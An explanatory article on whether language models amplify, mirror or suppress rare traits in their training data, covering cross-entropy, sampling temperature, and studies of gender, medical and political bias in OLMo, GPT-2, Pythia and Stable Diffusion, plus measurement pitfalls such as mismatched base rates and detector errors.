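# Do language models amplify or mirror rare behaviours in their training data?

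## What it means to amplify, mirror or suppress

A language model is a computer program that learns statistical patterns from a large body of text and uses them to write. Many of the things that worry people in its writing are rare in its training text, such as threats, a particular stereotype, a passage that appeared once on one website, or a story in which an AI deceives its makers. The model amplifies such a thing if it produces it more often than the training text does, mirrors it if it produces it about as often, and suppresses it if it produces it less often.

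The difference matters to the many developers who try to shape a model's behaviour by choosing its training text. If models mirror their training data, removing half of the toxic documents should remove roughly half of the toxic output. If models amplify rare behaviours, a few remaining toxic documents can still cause too much toxic output. If models suppress rare behaviours, removing the documents may hardly be worth the effort.

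### From text to probabilities

A model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far (the context), it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. In an example from *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook by Jurafsky and Martin (2026), the context is "So long and thanks for", and the model gives "all" a probability of 44%, "the" 33%, "your" 15% and "that" 8%. To generate text by sampling, the software draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the context, and repeats. The main alternative, greedy decoding, always takes the most likely token.

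Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training. The model repeatedly predicts the next token in a large text corpus, and the training procedure adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers inside it) to reduce its error. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Post-training then uses example answers, human preferences or rewards to turn the base model into an assistant.

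Developers filter, mix and upsample text before pretraining a model on it. Filtering removes documents that a word list or a classifier flags. The mixing ratio sets the share of training tokens that comes from each source, such as books or computer code. Upsampling raises the share of some kind of document by repeating it or adding synthetic examples. Each of these steps changes the text the model sees, so to tell whether the model has amplified a behaviour, researchers need to count how often the behaviour appears in that text rather than in the raw web.

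### Rates, ratios and differences

The base rate of a trait is how often it occurs in the training data. Its output rate is how often it occurs in text that the model generates, counted in the same unit and under stated prompts. The amplification ratio is the second divided by the first:

$$\text{amplification ratio} = \frac{\text{output rate}}{\text{base rate}}$$

A ratio above 1 is amplification, a ratio of 1 is mirroring, and a ratio below 1 is suppression. *From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse* (2026), a study of models' writing style, uses the same ratio. For each of 24 features, it divides the feature's frequency in 1,000 generated texts by its frequency in a large sample of the corpus.

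Counting the corpus and the output in different units can make a model seem to amplify a behaviour when it doesn't. If a phrase appears in 1% of sentences, independently of one another, then about 18% of twenty-sentence documents contain it at least once. Someone who counted the corpus by sentence and the output by document would find an eighteenfold amplification even if the model copied the corpus perfectly.

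Some researchers report a difference in percentage points instead of a ratio, and the two can rank the same findings in opposite order. Suppose a slur rises from 0.1% of sentences in the data to 0.3% in the output, while a common pronoun rises from 40% to 60%. The slur has the larger ratio (3 versus 1.5), but the pronoun has the larger difference (20 points versus 0.2). The ratio is usually more informative for rare traits, because even a tripling can amount to a fraction of a percentage point. However, the ratio cannot exceed 1.25 for a trait with a base rate of 80%, and it is undefined for a trait that is absent from the data.

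### Why mirroring is the default expectation

The case for expecting mirroring comes from the error that pretraining minimises, which is called cross-entropy loss. At each position in the corpus, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next. Take a context that occurs many times, and suppose that the next token is option A in a share $p$ of cases and option B in the rest. A model that gives A the probability $q$ has the average loss

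$$L(q) = -p \log q - (1-p)\log(1-q).$$

The slope of this curve is $-p/q + (1-p)/(1-q)$, which is zero only at $q = p$, and the loss rises on both sides. With $p$ at 2% and natural logarithms, the loss is 0.098 when the model also gives A 2%, 0.102 when it gives 1%, and 0.104 when it gives 4%. A model that gives A zero probability has an infinite loss, because A sometimes occurs.

The same holds for any number of options. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) sets out the general identity that cross-entropy equals a constant plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence between data and model. This divergence measures mismatch. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are equal. So the best possible predictor mirrors the data, and the loss does not reward it for favouring common things or dwelling on shocking ones.

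Training pushes a model only weakly towards the exact frequency of a rare option. If the model assigns half the correct probability to an option that occurs 2% of the time, its average loss rises by about 0.004. The same error on a 30% option raises the loss by about 0.072, some eighteen times as much. A model can therefore predict very well overall and still be off by a factor of two on something rare.

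The argument so far concerns single tokens, but most traits of interest are properties of whole sentences or documents. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) extends it to the set of all outputs to which a model gives more than a certain probability. If the model gives this set more total probability than its share of the training data, then scaling those outputs' probabilities down slightly, and all others up to compensate, would reduce the loss. The excess therefore cannot exist if training has reached a point where no small adjustment reduces the loss and the model is flexible enough to make this adjustment.

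Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, generalise this to answers sorted by meaning. They tested models from several families by drawing many answers to each question and grouping those that meant the same thing. Base models that replied in a word or a sentence were well calibrated, so an answer that made up about 70% of a model's samples, for example, was right about 70% of the time. Calibration broke down after post-training with rewards, and also when the models wrote out their reasoning first. The base-model results are good evidence that pretraining gets frequencies roughly right at the level of meaning. They don't prove that a model mirrors every trait, because calibration is a weaker property than matching. As Kalai and colleagues point out, a model that spread its probability evenly over all possible strings would pass their calibration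 test even if it had learned nothing about the language.

### What the argument assumes

The argument holds only if there is enough data to estimate the frequencies accurately and the model has enough capacity to store them, and neither is guaranteed. Kalai and colleagues note that matching the training distribution exactly would take a prohibitive amount of data, and data are scarcest for rare traits.

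Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained small models from scratch on 5,000 mathematical problems, each of which appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. A model that mirrored this data perfectly would give each solution half of the probability. When one consistent false rule produced all the wrong solutions to a type of problem, a model with 86 million parameters gave the correct ones 48.8% of the probability, or 49.3% when both solutions had the same length. When the errors were random, the correct solutions received 59.0%. Larger models, with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters, showed the same contrast on a similar corpus, at about 50% for consistent errors and 55–57% for random ones.

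The model therefore mirrored the training frequencies almost exactly when both options followed a learnable pattern, but was off by several percentage points when one of them was noise. Capacity also mattered. When the errors were random, the smallest model gave the correct solutions a probability of only 18.6%, partly because it put much of its probability on wrong answers that never appeared in the corpus.

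Models trained on natural text can amplify some of its features and suppress others. In *Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?*, Wu and Farnia (2026) took prefixes of three to five tokens from the corpora behind three families of open models and compared the models' continuations, two to four tokens long, with the real ones. They measured variety as an effective number of distinguishable continuations. For OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, the training text scored 339, plain sampling 297 and greedy decoding 219. For Pythia and GPT-Neo, plain sampling scored about 8% below the training text. These scores don't measure the rate of any one trait, but the lost variety probably comes from the less common continuations.

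In *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025) find the opposite problem in longer texts. They had base models write up to 1,024 tokens and tracked how unpredictable each successive token was. Human text stays about equally unpredictable throughout, but the models' text grew steadily less predictable. Models train only on human-written context, but as they generate, more and more of the context is their own writing, so small errors build up and carry the text away from anything they trained on. Scale helps very little. At the rate the study estimates for ordinary prose, cutting the error by a factor of ten would take about ten billion times as much data. The two findings are compatible because the earlier one concerns the first few tokens after a human prefix, while this drift develops over hundreds.

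The contexts can stop matching through drift, or because a prompt is unlike anything in the corpus. Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models*, asked models for one random number from a specified distribution, such as a Poisson distribution with a mean of four. The models did this badly, unsurprisingly, since ordinary text contains few such requests followed by properly random replies. The team then trained the models further, using ordinary cross-entropy loss on answers drawn from many different distributions. The typical error on distributions the models had not practised fell by a factor of two to four. Training on samples therefore taught the models frequencies once the training contexts resembled the test.

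The assumption about contexts also limits what mirroring means. The loss rewards a model for matching frequencies *given a context*, which doesn't guarantee that its outputs will match overall frequencies. Suppose a trait appears 90% of the time in one kind of context and never appears elsewhere. If that kind of context makes up 2% of the corpus, the trait's overall base rate is 1.8%. If every prompt in an experiment is of that kind, a perfect mirror will have an output rate of 90% and an apparent amplification ratio of 50. A matched base rate corrects for this by counting the trait only in training text that resembles the prompts.

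### What temperature does to rare options

Even a model with perfect probabilities will not mirror its data if the software alters those probabilities before sampling. It very often does, through a setting called the sampling temperature. The model first computes a raw score for each token. The software divides the scores by the temperature $T$ and then converts them into probabilities, which has the effect of raising each original probability to the power $1/T$ and rescaling:

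$$p_i' = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

A temperature of 1 leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. A temperature below 1 makes likely tokens more likely and unlikely ones less likely, while a temperature above 1 moves the probabilities closer together. In an example from Jurafsky and Martin, a temperature of 0.5 raises the probability of "all" from 44% to 59%, lowers "that" from 8% to 2%, and hardly changes "the", the second most likely token.

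Suppose a single token decides whether a text will show some trait, and the model has learned the frequencies exactly. The table gives the probability of an option when there are only two.

| Share in the data | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0.7 | Temperature 0.5 | Greedy decoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2% | 0.4% | 0.04% | 0% |
| 30% | 30% | 23% | 16% | 0% |
| 70% | 70% | 77% | 84% | 100% |
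| 98% | 98% | 99.6% | 99.96% | 100% |

*From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse* measures its ratios at temperature 0.7, an ordinary setting. At that temperature, the 2% option has an amplification ratio of about 0.2 and the 30% option has one of about 0.8. The rarer option loses a much larger share of its probability because temperature acts on the odds, turning 1 to 49 into roughly 1 to 260. All of this suppression comes from the temperature setting, not from what the model learned.

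Real traits rarely depend on a single token, and how a trait is distributed across tokens, wordings and contexts affects how much its rate changes. If a trait needs two successive choices of 30% each, its rate drops from 9% to about 5% at temperature 0.7. Splitting a trait over many wordings reduces its rate more. Suppose half of all replies in the data are polite refusals with ten equally common openings, and the other half begin with the single word "Sure". Each refusal opening has only a 5% probability, so refusals fall from 50% to about 27% at temperature 0.7, and greedy decoding removes them entirely. The trait with a 1.8% base rate that sits almost entirely in one kind of context becomes slightly more common across a representative set of prompts, at about 1.9%, because it is the likely option in that context. If the same 1.8% were spread evenly across every context, it would drop to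 about 0.3%.

A low temperature, then, amplifies whatever is likeliest at each step, and that is often, but not always, whatever is commonest overall.

### The origin of the question in image labelling

The modern discussion of amplification began with programs that label pictures. In *Men Also Like Shopping*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017) studied a system that labels the activity in a photograph, the person doing it and the objects involved. In the training photographs of cooking, 33% of the cooks were men and 67% were women. When the trained system labelled new photographs, which the researchers assumed had the same make-up, 16% of its cooking labels identified the cook as a man and 84% as a woman.

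The figures in the paper's summary, 33% and 68%, are easy to misread because they are the gaps between women and men before and after. The size of the change also depends on the measure. It is 17 percentage points for either sex, but as a ratio it is an amplification of 1.25 for women and a suppression to about 0.5 for men.

Cooking was an extreme case. The average shift towards the sex already in the majority was 5.0 percentage points across 212 activities, and 3.6 points across 66 types of object in a second dataset. Only 46% of the activities showed any amplification. The shift tended to be larger where the training data were more lopsided, averaging 7.2 points for activities in which one sex made up over 70% of the examples. Zhao and colleagues reduced the effect without retraining, by requiring the predicted labels as a whole to stay near the proportions in the training data. This removed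 about 40% of the amplification for activities on new test images, with almost no loss of accuracy.

A labelling program of this kind computes a score for each possible answer and reports only the highest-scoring one. Suppose it can detect that someone is cooking but not whether that person is a man or a woman. If it has learned the frequencies perfectly, it gives "woman" a probability of 67% and reports a woman every time. Its answers therefore overstate the share of women, even though its probabilities mirror the data. This is equivalent to greedy decoding, and it accounts for much of the worry that machine learning inherently amplifies bias.

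In *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification*, Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues (2022) looked for the conditions under which classifiers amplify bias. They sorted small images into two classes and inverted some of them, more often in one class than in the other, so that inversion stood in for a group attribute such as sex or ethnicity. This let them control how strongly group and class were linked. The classifiers did not amplify bias when there was no link, but did at intermediate strengths.

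Amplification also depended on the model and its training. Networks with too little capacity amplified strongly, very large ones less so, and those in between least. Medium-sized training sets led to more amplification than very small or very large ones. Amplification was strongest early in training, then faded, and rose slightly near the end. It was only weakly linked to overconfidence.

In Hall and colleagues' experiments, amplification depended on whether the group was easier to recognise than the class. Inversion is obvious, while telling the classes apart takes finer distinctions, so early in training the networks used the group as a shortcut to the class. When the researchers swapped the roles, making inversion the class and the picture's content the group, the early amplification turned into suppression. When they blended a picture showing the class with one showing the group, amplification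 appeared only as the group picture became more visible than the class picture.

These findings come from image classifiers with two possible answers, and Hall and colleagues leave language models to later work. A language model sampling at temperature 1 does not always choose the most likely answer, so we have no reason to expect the halving that Zhao's team saw among male cooks. The shortcut mechanism could carry over, since a language model with limited capacity may also rely on crude cues in text, but that needs separate evidence. Krestnikov's experiment gives an idea of how much always choosing the likelier answer can exaggerate. When the errors were random, his 86-million-parameter model gave a higher probability to the correct solution than to the wrong one from its training data in 87% of comparisons, although the correct solutions held only 59% of the probability.

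### Three yardsticks

Whether a model amplifies a behaviour depends on what its output is compared with. Writers on the subject use at least three standards: the training data, the facts of the world, and human beings. The same output can count as amplification by one standard and suppression by another.

Text is a poor record of how often things happen, because people rarely write down what everyone knows. Researchers call this reporting bias. *Visual Commonsense in Pretrained Unimodal and Multimodal Models* (2022) points out that news text mentions plane crashes far more than motorcycle crashes, although motorcycle crashes may well be more common. *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022) suggests that this bias makes it harder for models to tell likely events from unlikely ones, because unlikely events are overrepresented in the corpus.

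*The World of an Octopus* (Paik, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues, 2021) used the colours of objects to compare language models with both the world and their data. The two can differ. In Google's collection of digitised books, for example, "green banana" is more than four times as frequent as "yellow banana". The team asked people how often each of 521 everyday objects has each of eleven colours, then compared these ratings with the colours in text and the colours that language models predicted. The models' predictions were closer to the text than to the ratings. The models were therefore wrong about the colours of real objects, but they roughly matched their data, as the cross-entropy argument predicts.

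Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022), in *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, asked models as large as GPT-3 and PaLM for the typical colours of objects and concluded that very large models can overcome some kinds of reporting bias. If the training text pairs "banana" with "green" more often than with "yellow", a model that answers "yellow" has suppressed green bananas by a crude count of word pairs. It may still mirror the text accurately, because a passing mention of a green banana is a different context from a sentence that begins "Most bananas are", which probably does end in "yellow" in the training text.

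Comparing a model with people does not show whether it amplifies its training data. *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (2026) argues that models do more than mirror their data. Its evidence includes models' preference for text written by other models, and the biases they develop in selection tasks towards invented social groups, about which no prejudice can yet exist. These are hard to explain as copying, and because the invented groups have no base rate, no amplification ratio can be calculated for them. Much of the wider case, however, rests on comparing models with human judgement. The people who write most of the web are not representative of humanity, and what they publish is not a fair sample of what they think. A model could be more prejudiced than the average person and still less prejudiced than its training text, so testing for amplification requires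 counting how often the prejudice appears in that text.

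## Gender and occupation in OLMo and its training data

Researchers can count how often a prejudice appears in a model's training text only if the developer publishes that text, and few developers do. OLMo's developer published both the model and Dolma, the corpus of about three trillion tokens that supplied its pretraining text. In *How Far Can Bias Go?*, Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (2024) used OLMo and Dolma to test whether a seven-billion-parameter OLMo model associates occupations with men and women more strongly than its training text does.

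### How the study counted men and women

The team retrieved 100,000 Dolma documents for each of 220 occupations. They looked for sentences that contained both the occupation and a gendered word, such as "she", "him" or "uncle". The base rate for each occupation is the share of these pairings in which the gendered word is female.

To measure the output rate, they gave the base model 23 unfinished statements about each occupation. Thirteen were neutral ("On a typical day, the plumber"), five were complimentary and five were critical. They drew 50 responses to each statement under each of four sampling settings. Two settings used plain sampling, at temperatures of 1 and 0.7. The other two sampled only from the most likely tokens, either the top 40 or the top ones that together hold 90% of the probability.

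This came to about a million responses for each of the three models, and over 3 million in total. The second model was OLMo after supervised tuning on example answers. The third, OLMo 7B Instruct, also had preference tuning, which uses pairs of better and worse answers. A response counted as female if it contained female words and no male ones, and as male if the reverse was true. The team discarded responses that contained both or neither.

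They summarised each set of texts by its average distance from an even split. If $w_o$ is the women's share for occupation $o$, the stereotype score is

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{220}\sum_{o} |w_o - 0.5|.$$

The score is 0 if every occupation has equal shares of women and men, and 0.5 if every occupation consists entirely of one sex. A 75–25 split gives 0.25, whichever sex has the majority.

In Dolma, only 28 of the 220 occupations lean female. Homemaker is the most female, at 84.8%. Construction jobs have a score of 0.37, which corresponds to a women's share of about 13%. Most occupations also have a lower share of women in Dolma than in US labour statistics, so the training data already underrepresents women.

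| Text | Stereotype score | Average change in women's share, compared with Dolma |
|---|---|---|
| Dolma | 0.25 | – |
| OLMo base model | 0.35 | −8.5 points |
| After supervised tuning | 0.21 | +10.5 points |
| After preference tuning (Instruct) | 0.25 | +27.1 points |

### The base model wrote about fewer women

Women's share was lower in the base model's output than in Dolma for all of the 22 occupational sectors except cleaning. In construction, it fell from about 13% to about 6%. The amplification ratio there was roughly 0.5 for women and about 1.08 for men, whose ratio changed less because they already had most of the pairings.

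This was mostly a general shift towards men. The scores for personal care jobs such as hairdresser and nanny, which as a group lean female in Dolma, imply that women's share fell from about 58% to 52%. It would have risen if the model had exaggerated each occupation's existing leaning.

In different places, Thaler and colleagues write that the base model "largely mirrors" the biases in its data, that the disparity is "slightly amplified", and that the model "significantly amplifies" it. The first description fits the pattern across occupations. Jobs with more women in Dolma tend to have more women in the output, and this correlation was strong across all prompts and sampling settings. But the correlation doesn't show whether the model changes the overall share of women, because a model that halved that share in every occupation would still correlate perfectly with its data.

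The other two descriptions are about the level, and they differ only in how large they make a fall of 8.5 points sound. A fall of that size is not slight where women make up 25% of the pairings, because it removes about a third of their share.

Low temperatures suppress rarer options, so the sampling settings may have contributed to the fall in the women's share. Thaler and colleagues found that the setting and the type of prompt together explained less than 3% of the variation in that share ($R^2$ below 0.03), and concluded that neither mattered much in practice. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because occupations differ so much that almost anything else will explain little of the variation. Suppose the women's share has a standard deviation of 20 points across occupations, and a temperature of 0.7 lowers it by 7 points, as it does for a single-token option with a 30% share. If a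 quarter of the responses used that temperature, the effect would explain only about 2% of the variation. However, it would also add less than two points to the average fall, so temperature is unlikely to be the main cause.

### Why Instruct has the same score as the data

Preference tuning brought the average stereotype score back to 0.25, the same as Dolma's, but left the women's share 27 points above Dolma's. The score measures distance from an even split, regardless of which gender has the larger share. In architecture and engineering, women have about 19% of the pairings in Dolma (0.31 below an even split) and about 70% in Instruct's responses (0.20 above it). Protective services, such as policing, went from about 21% women to an even split, while cleaning went from almost even, with a score of 0.02, to a score of 0.33. Some sectors moved closer to an even split and others moved further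 away, and these changes offset each other in the average. Someone who saw only the average scores might conclude that Instruct mirrors its pretraining data.

The women's share rose by 52 points in the sciences but by only 7 points in installation and repair, where men are still the majority.

Simple mirroring of the tuning data doesn't explain this, because both datasets lean male. In the supervised tuning examples, 61% of the gendered associations were male. In the preference data, the average imbalance towards men was 12.8% in the better answers and 20.4% in the worse ones. Thaler and colleagues suggest that this gap pushed the model towards women. That is plausible, because preference tuning makes the better answers more likely relative to the worse ones. The model learns from the difference between the two sets of answers, so its output need not match the frequencies in either. The cross-entropy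 argument for mirroring doesn't apply to this kind of training.

The prompts may also have contributed. The base model cannot reliably follow instructions, so it received sentence fragments, while the tuned models received requests, such as "describe a specific person with this job". A fragment like "The plumber works" can lead to a passage about plumbers in general, whereas the request requires an invented individual. The study therefore can't show how much of the change between the base model and Instruct came from the tuning.

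### Could the counting rules explain the gap?

The study counted pairings of gender and occupation within sentences in Dolma, the training corpus, but in OLMo's output it counted whole responses, after discarding those that mentioned both sexes.

Suppose a response contains two gendered words, and each independently has a 30% chance of being female. Both are female in 9% of responses and both are male in 49%. The other 42% are mixed, so the team would discard them. Women's share of the remaining responses is 9 out of 58, or about 16%, even though the model mirrored the base rate of 30% exactly. Discarding mixed responses changes the share by the same amount as a temperature of 0.5 changes a choice between two tokens. In practice the effect should be much weaker, because a response usually follows one person and repeats the same pronoun. It would matter more in longer responses with several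 characters.

The gendered words may also refer to someone other than the worker. The sentence "Her plumber arrived late" pairs "plumber" with a female word, although the plumber's sex is unknown. A prompt that begins "The plumber" makes the plumber the subject, so later pronouns are more likely to refer to the plumber. If 10% of the plumbers in Dolma were women, but 30% of the gendered words near "plumber" referred to someone else, who was equally likely to be a man or a woman, the measured base rate would be 22%. A model that mirrored the data perfectly would write about women plumbers 10% of the time, which would appear to be a fall of 12 points, more than the study reports.

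Some of the occupation names are also ambiguous, such as "model", "conductor" and "driver". A sentence about a climate model can add to the corpus count, while a prompt about hiring a model makes the meaning clear. Udagawa, Zhao and colleagues (2025) met the same problem in *Bias Analysis and Mitigation through Protected Attribute Detection and Regard Classification* when they searched web text for social groups. Keywords such as "blind" and "Asian" produced many false matches, such as blind dates and Asian cuisine, so the team trained a classifier to remove them.

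Each of these problems could make a model that mirrors its training data appear to amplify it, much as a mismatch between training captions and prompts inflated the apparent gender bias of the image generator Stable Diffusion. But they should make female-leaning occupations look more female in the output, so they can't explain why personal care jobs looked less female. One possible reason is that older text often uses "he" for an unspecified worker, and a prompt like "The hairdresser works" may lead the model to imitate that kind of text. Calculating the base rate from only the Dolma sentences that open in a similar way would test this.

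The study gives good evidence that OLMo's base model reproduces Dolma's male lean and the rough order of its occupations. It is still uncertain whether the model amplifies that lean, because differences in counting could explain much or all of the 8.5-point gap.

### GPT-2 under a single counting rule

An earlier study of GPT-2 Medium, a small model that OpenAI released in 2019, avoided this mismatch and found almost no amplification. *Trustworthy Social Bias Measurement* (Bommasani and Liang, 2022) counted only three-sentence passages that mention a profession and contain words for just one sex. It applied this rule to both GPT-2's training data and 250,000 texts that the model wrote without a prompt, so discarding mixed passages affected both in the same way. Using no prompts also helped, because kinds of text that are rare in training should be about equally rare in unprompted samples.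 The generated text was marginally less gender-biased than the training data.

However, Bommasani and Liang found more bias inside GPT-2 than in its training data. The model turns each word into a list of numbers, called a representation, that depends on the word's context. The researchers measured this bias by training a simple classifier, known as a probe, to predict from a profession's representation whether the passage linked it to men or women. Much of the added bias did not appear in the generated text, but they warn that such hidden bias could still affect behaviour if developers later train the model for another task.

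The finding about representations is less certain than the one about generated text, because it compares a word count with the predictions of a trained classifier. The study also covered only a few professions and a much weaker model than OLMo. Even so, its comparison of data and output is the cleaner of the two and gives a reason to doubt that language models reliably amplify gender stereotypes in the text they generate.

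Bommasani and Liang also stress that a bias score needs a stated reference, and Thaler and colleagues use an even split. If the reference were Dolma instead, each model's score would be its average distance from Dolma, which can't be smaller than its average shift. The base model would score at least 0.09, the supervised model at least 0.11 and Instruct at least 0.27, even though Instruct's original score is identical to Dolma's.

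### Changing the pronouns during training

Comparing a corpus with a model's output cannot show that the corpus caused the output. In *Pythia*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) tested for a causal effect by changing the training data. They had trained a family of models on the same text in the same order and saved copies along the way, so they could repeat part of the training with a single alteration. For four models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, they repeated the last 7% of training (21 billion tokens) with masculine pronouns replaced by feminine ones. For a model with 1.4 billion parameters, they also tried altering the last 21%.

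The team then ran two tests of stereotyping. WinoBias tests which pronoun the model predicts for an occupation. CrowS-Pairs measures how often the model assigns a higher probability to a stereotyped sentence than to a less stereotyped version. Bias fell on both tests, though on CrowS-Pairs the drop was clearest in the larger models. On WinoBias, the largest model went from favouring stereotyped pronouns to favouring the opposite ones. The models' general ability to predict text barely declined.

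This is causal evidence that pronoun frequencies affect a model's preferences. It also suggests that text seen late in training can have a disproportionately large influence. If masculine pronouns accompany an occupation 80% of the time, making all of them feminine in the last 7% of training raises the overall feminine share only from 20% to about 26%, so a model that mirrored its whole training run would still prefer "he".

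However, both tests record only which of two options the model assigns a higher probability, so a small change in probability can flip the result. The tests therefore can't provide an amplification ratio.

### Diseases and demographic groups

The link between corpus counts and model preferences is much weaker for medical text. In *Cross-Care*, Chen, Gallifant and colleagues (2024) counted how often the names of 89 diseases appeared near words for sexes and ethnic groups in the Pile, the English corpus used to train Pythia. They then compared the likelihoods that Pythia and Mamba, another model family trained on the Pile, assigned to sentences about different groups, such as one stating that patients with a given disease are usually women. They averaged the results over ten such templates to rank the groups for each disease.

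Men were the most frequently mentioned sex for 59 of the 89 diseases in the Pile. The models' rankings by sex partly matched the corpus, but larger models generally matched it less closely. The models' rankings by ethnicity were generally a poor match. White people ranked first in the corpus for 87 diseases, but the models often ranked Black people first. Indigenous people ranked second to last in the corpus for 86 diseases, while the models almost always ranked Hispanic people there. Pacific Islanders ranked last in both the corpus and the models.

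These mismatches don't show that the model simply amplifies or suppresses what is in its training data. The count included any mention within 250 tokens, and Chen and colleagues didn't separate "white" as an ethnic group from "white" in "white blood cells". More importantly, as with the green bananas, a passing mention is not a statement about what is usual, and a larger model may be better at telling the two apart.

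For the 15 diseases with suitable US health statistics, the rankings from Pythia and Mamba had almost no correlation with the diseases' actual prevalence in each group, so departing from the counts did not make the rankings more medically accurate.

### Political leaning

Political opinions are harder to count than pronouns, but they raise the same problem of pattern and level. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) used other language models to classify large samples of documents from the training data of OLMo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia. About 5% of the documents in the pretraining samples were political, and left-leaning ones outnumbered right-leaning ones by between 1.7 and 2.6 to one. In OLMo 3's post-training data, only about 2.5% of documents were political, but the left-to-right ratio was between 4.5 and 6.3 to one.

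The team then asked the models to respond to 239 policy statements from European voting-advice tools, and collected 2,160 answers to each by varying the wording and sampling repeatedly at temperature 1. They grouped the statements into eight issues, such as migration and the welfare state, and compared the models' support for each with the balance of supporting and opposing documents. The correlation averaged 0.88 across pairs of models and datasets. The exception was Pythia, which gave many invalid answers and had a correlation of 0.66 with the Pile, which was not statistically significant.

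Ceron and colleagues report that Xu and colleagues (2025), who used issues from US Supreme Court cases, also found a strong correlation between training data and models' political stances.

These correlations show that models tend to lean the same way as their data, but they are weak evidence about whether the models lean *further*. In the Pile, for example, about 75% of the documents that take a side on civil rights and gender equality support them. A model that mirrored this would express support about 75% of the time, but a model that always took the majority side could still correlate strongly with the data across the eight issues. For the same reason, the small rise in OLMo 3's correlation after supervised tuning, from 0.91 to 0.96, would be compatible with a large change in how strongly the model leans.

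The correlations also cannot show that a model's views came from its own corpus, because the corpora are so similar. Across the eight issues, the four pretraining datasets had an average correlation of 0.96 with one another. Falcon 2's answers correlated at 0.88 with RefinedWeb, its own pretraining data. RefinedWeb correlated at about 0.96 with Dolma 3, the main corpus for OLMo 3, so Falcon 2's answers must correlate at 0.70 or more with Dolma 3, even though Falcon 2 did not train on it.

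## Measurement errors that look like amplification

The image generator Stable Diffusion appears to exaggerate gender stereotypes, but most of the effect disappears when researchers compare its pictures with the right training images. They can make this comparison because Stable Diffusion was trained on LAION, a public collection of web images with captions. A badly chosen base rate can also make a language model appear to amplify a behaviour more than it does.

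Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, studied 62 occupations. They wrote four prompts that leave the person's sex open, such as "A photo of the face of an engineer", and generated 500 images for each prompt and occupation. For the base rate, they searched LAION for captions that mention the occupation and took 500 of the images at random. Software then classified the faces in both sets as male or female and discarded the unclear ones. If $G$ is the percentage of women in the generated images and $T$ the percentage in the training images, the amplification for an occupation is

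$$|G - 50| - |T - 50|.$$

The average was 12.57 percentage points.

### Matching the captions to the prompts

Women appear in 25% of the training images whose captions mention an engineer, but in only 10% of the generated ones. The difference arises because many captions state the person's sex, which people tend to mention when it is unexpected, while the prompts don't. Women appear in 40% of the engineer images whose captions contain a gender word, and in 10% of those whose captions don't. The model therefore mirrors the training images whose captions, like the prompts, contain no gender word.

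The captions for mechanics show the same pattern. They include the sex of 68% of the female mechanics but only 30% of the male ones. If 20% of all the mechanics were women, women would make up only about 10% of those with neutral captions.

Captions and prompts differ in other ways too. A caption with the word "president" may refer to the head of a company or a basketball team, while the prompt usually produces a national leader. Seshadri and colleagues therefore also tried only the 500 captions for each occupation whose wording was most similar to the prompt. Finally, they returned to the original random sample and used its captions as the prompts.

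| Training captions | Prompts | Average amplification |
|---|---|---|
| All that mention the occupation | Four standard prompts | 12.57 points |
| Those without gender words | Four standard prompts | 8.66 points |
| Those most similar to the prompts | Four standard prompts | 6.76 points |
| Similar and without gender words | Four standard prompts | 4.35 points |
| All that mention the occupation | The captions themselves | 0.68 points |

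With both restrictions on the captions, some amplification remained. It ranged from 1.11 points for "A photo of the face of" to 8.72 for "A portrait photo of", and was significantly above zero for two of the four prompts. The 0.68 points in the last row understate the model's amplification, because most captions state the person's sex and the model follows such instructions 98% of the time. For captions without gender words, amplification was 2.05 points.

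Seshadri and colleagues suggest that subtler mismatches may explain the rest. Another possible source is CLIP, a separate model that Stable Diffusion uses to interpret prompts and that was trained on private data. Image generators also commonly use a setting called guidance, which makes pictures follow the prompt more closely. Guidance also makes the pictures less varied, as a low temperature does for text.

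Matching explains the gap, but users who ask for an engineer still see a smaller share of women than appears in the training images of engineers. Matching can also mislead, since a researcher who is free to choose any subset of the training data can probably find one that agrees with the output. Choosing the matching rule before looking at the output is safer.

Studies of language models need the same check. Thaler and colleagues compared OLMo's answers to short prompts with Dolma sentences of all kinds, which can mislead. Counting headings or bullet points can mislead in the same way, because few web pages resemble a chatbot's reply.

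### Detectors that make mistakes

Even with well-matched text, a person or a program has to decide which texts show the trait. A detector's recall is the share of real cases that it catches. Its false-positive rate is the share of other texts that it flags by mistake. With a true rate $\theta$, recall $r$ and false-positive rate $f$, the measured rate is

$$\text{measured rate} = r\theta + f(1-\theta).$$

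Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) use this formula in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* to study errors in their estimates of how often Pinterest users see content that breaks the site's rules. They point out that if 0.1% of content breaks a rule and the detector wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, about half of its flags will be mistakes.

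Errors of this size can hide a large amplification. Suppose a trait occurs in 0.1% of training documents and 1% of a model's responses, and the detector finds 90% of the cases in each.

| False-positive rate | Measured base rate | Measured output rate | Measured ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.09% | 0.90% | 10 |
| 0.01% | 0.10% | 0.91% | 9.1 |
| 0.1% | 0.19% | 1.00% | 5.3 |
| 1% | 1.09% | 1.89% | 1.7 |
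| 5% | 5.09% | 5.85% | 1.2 |

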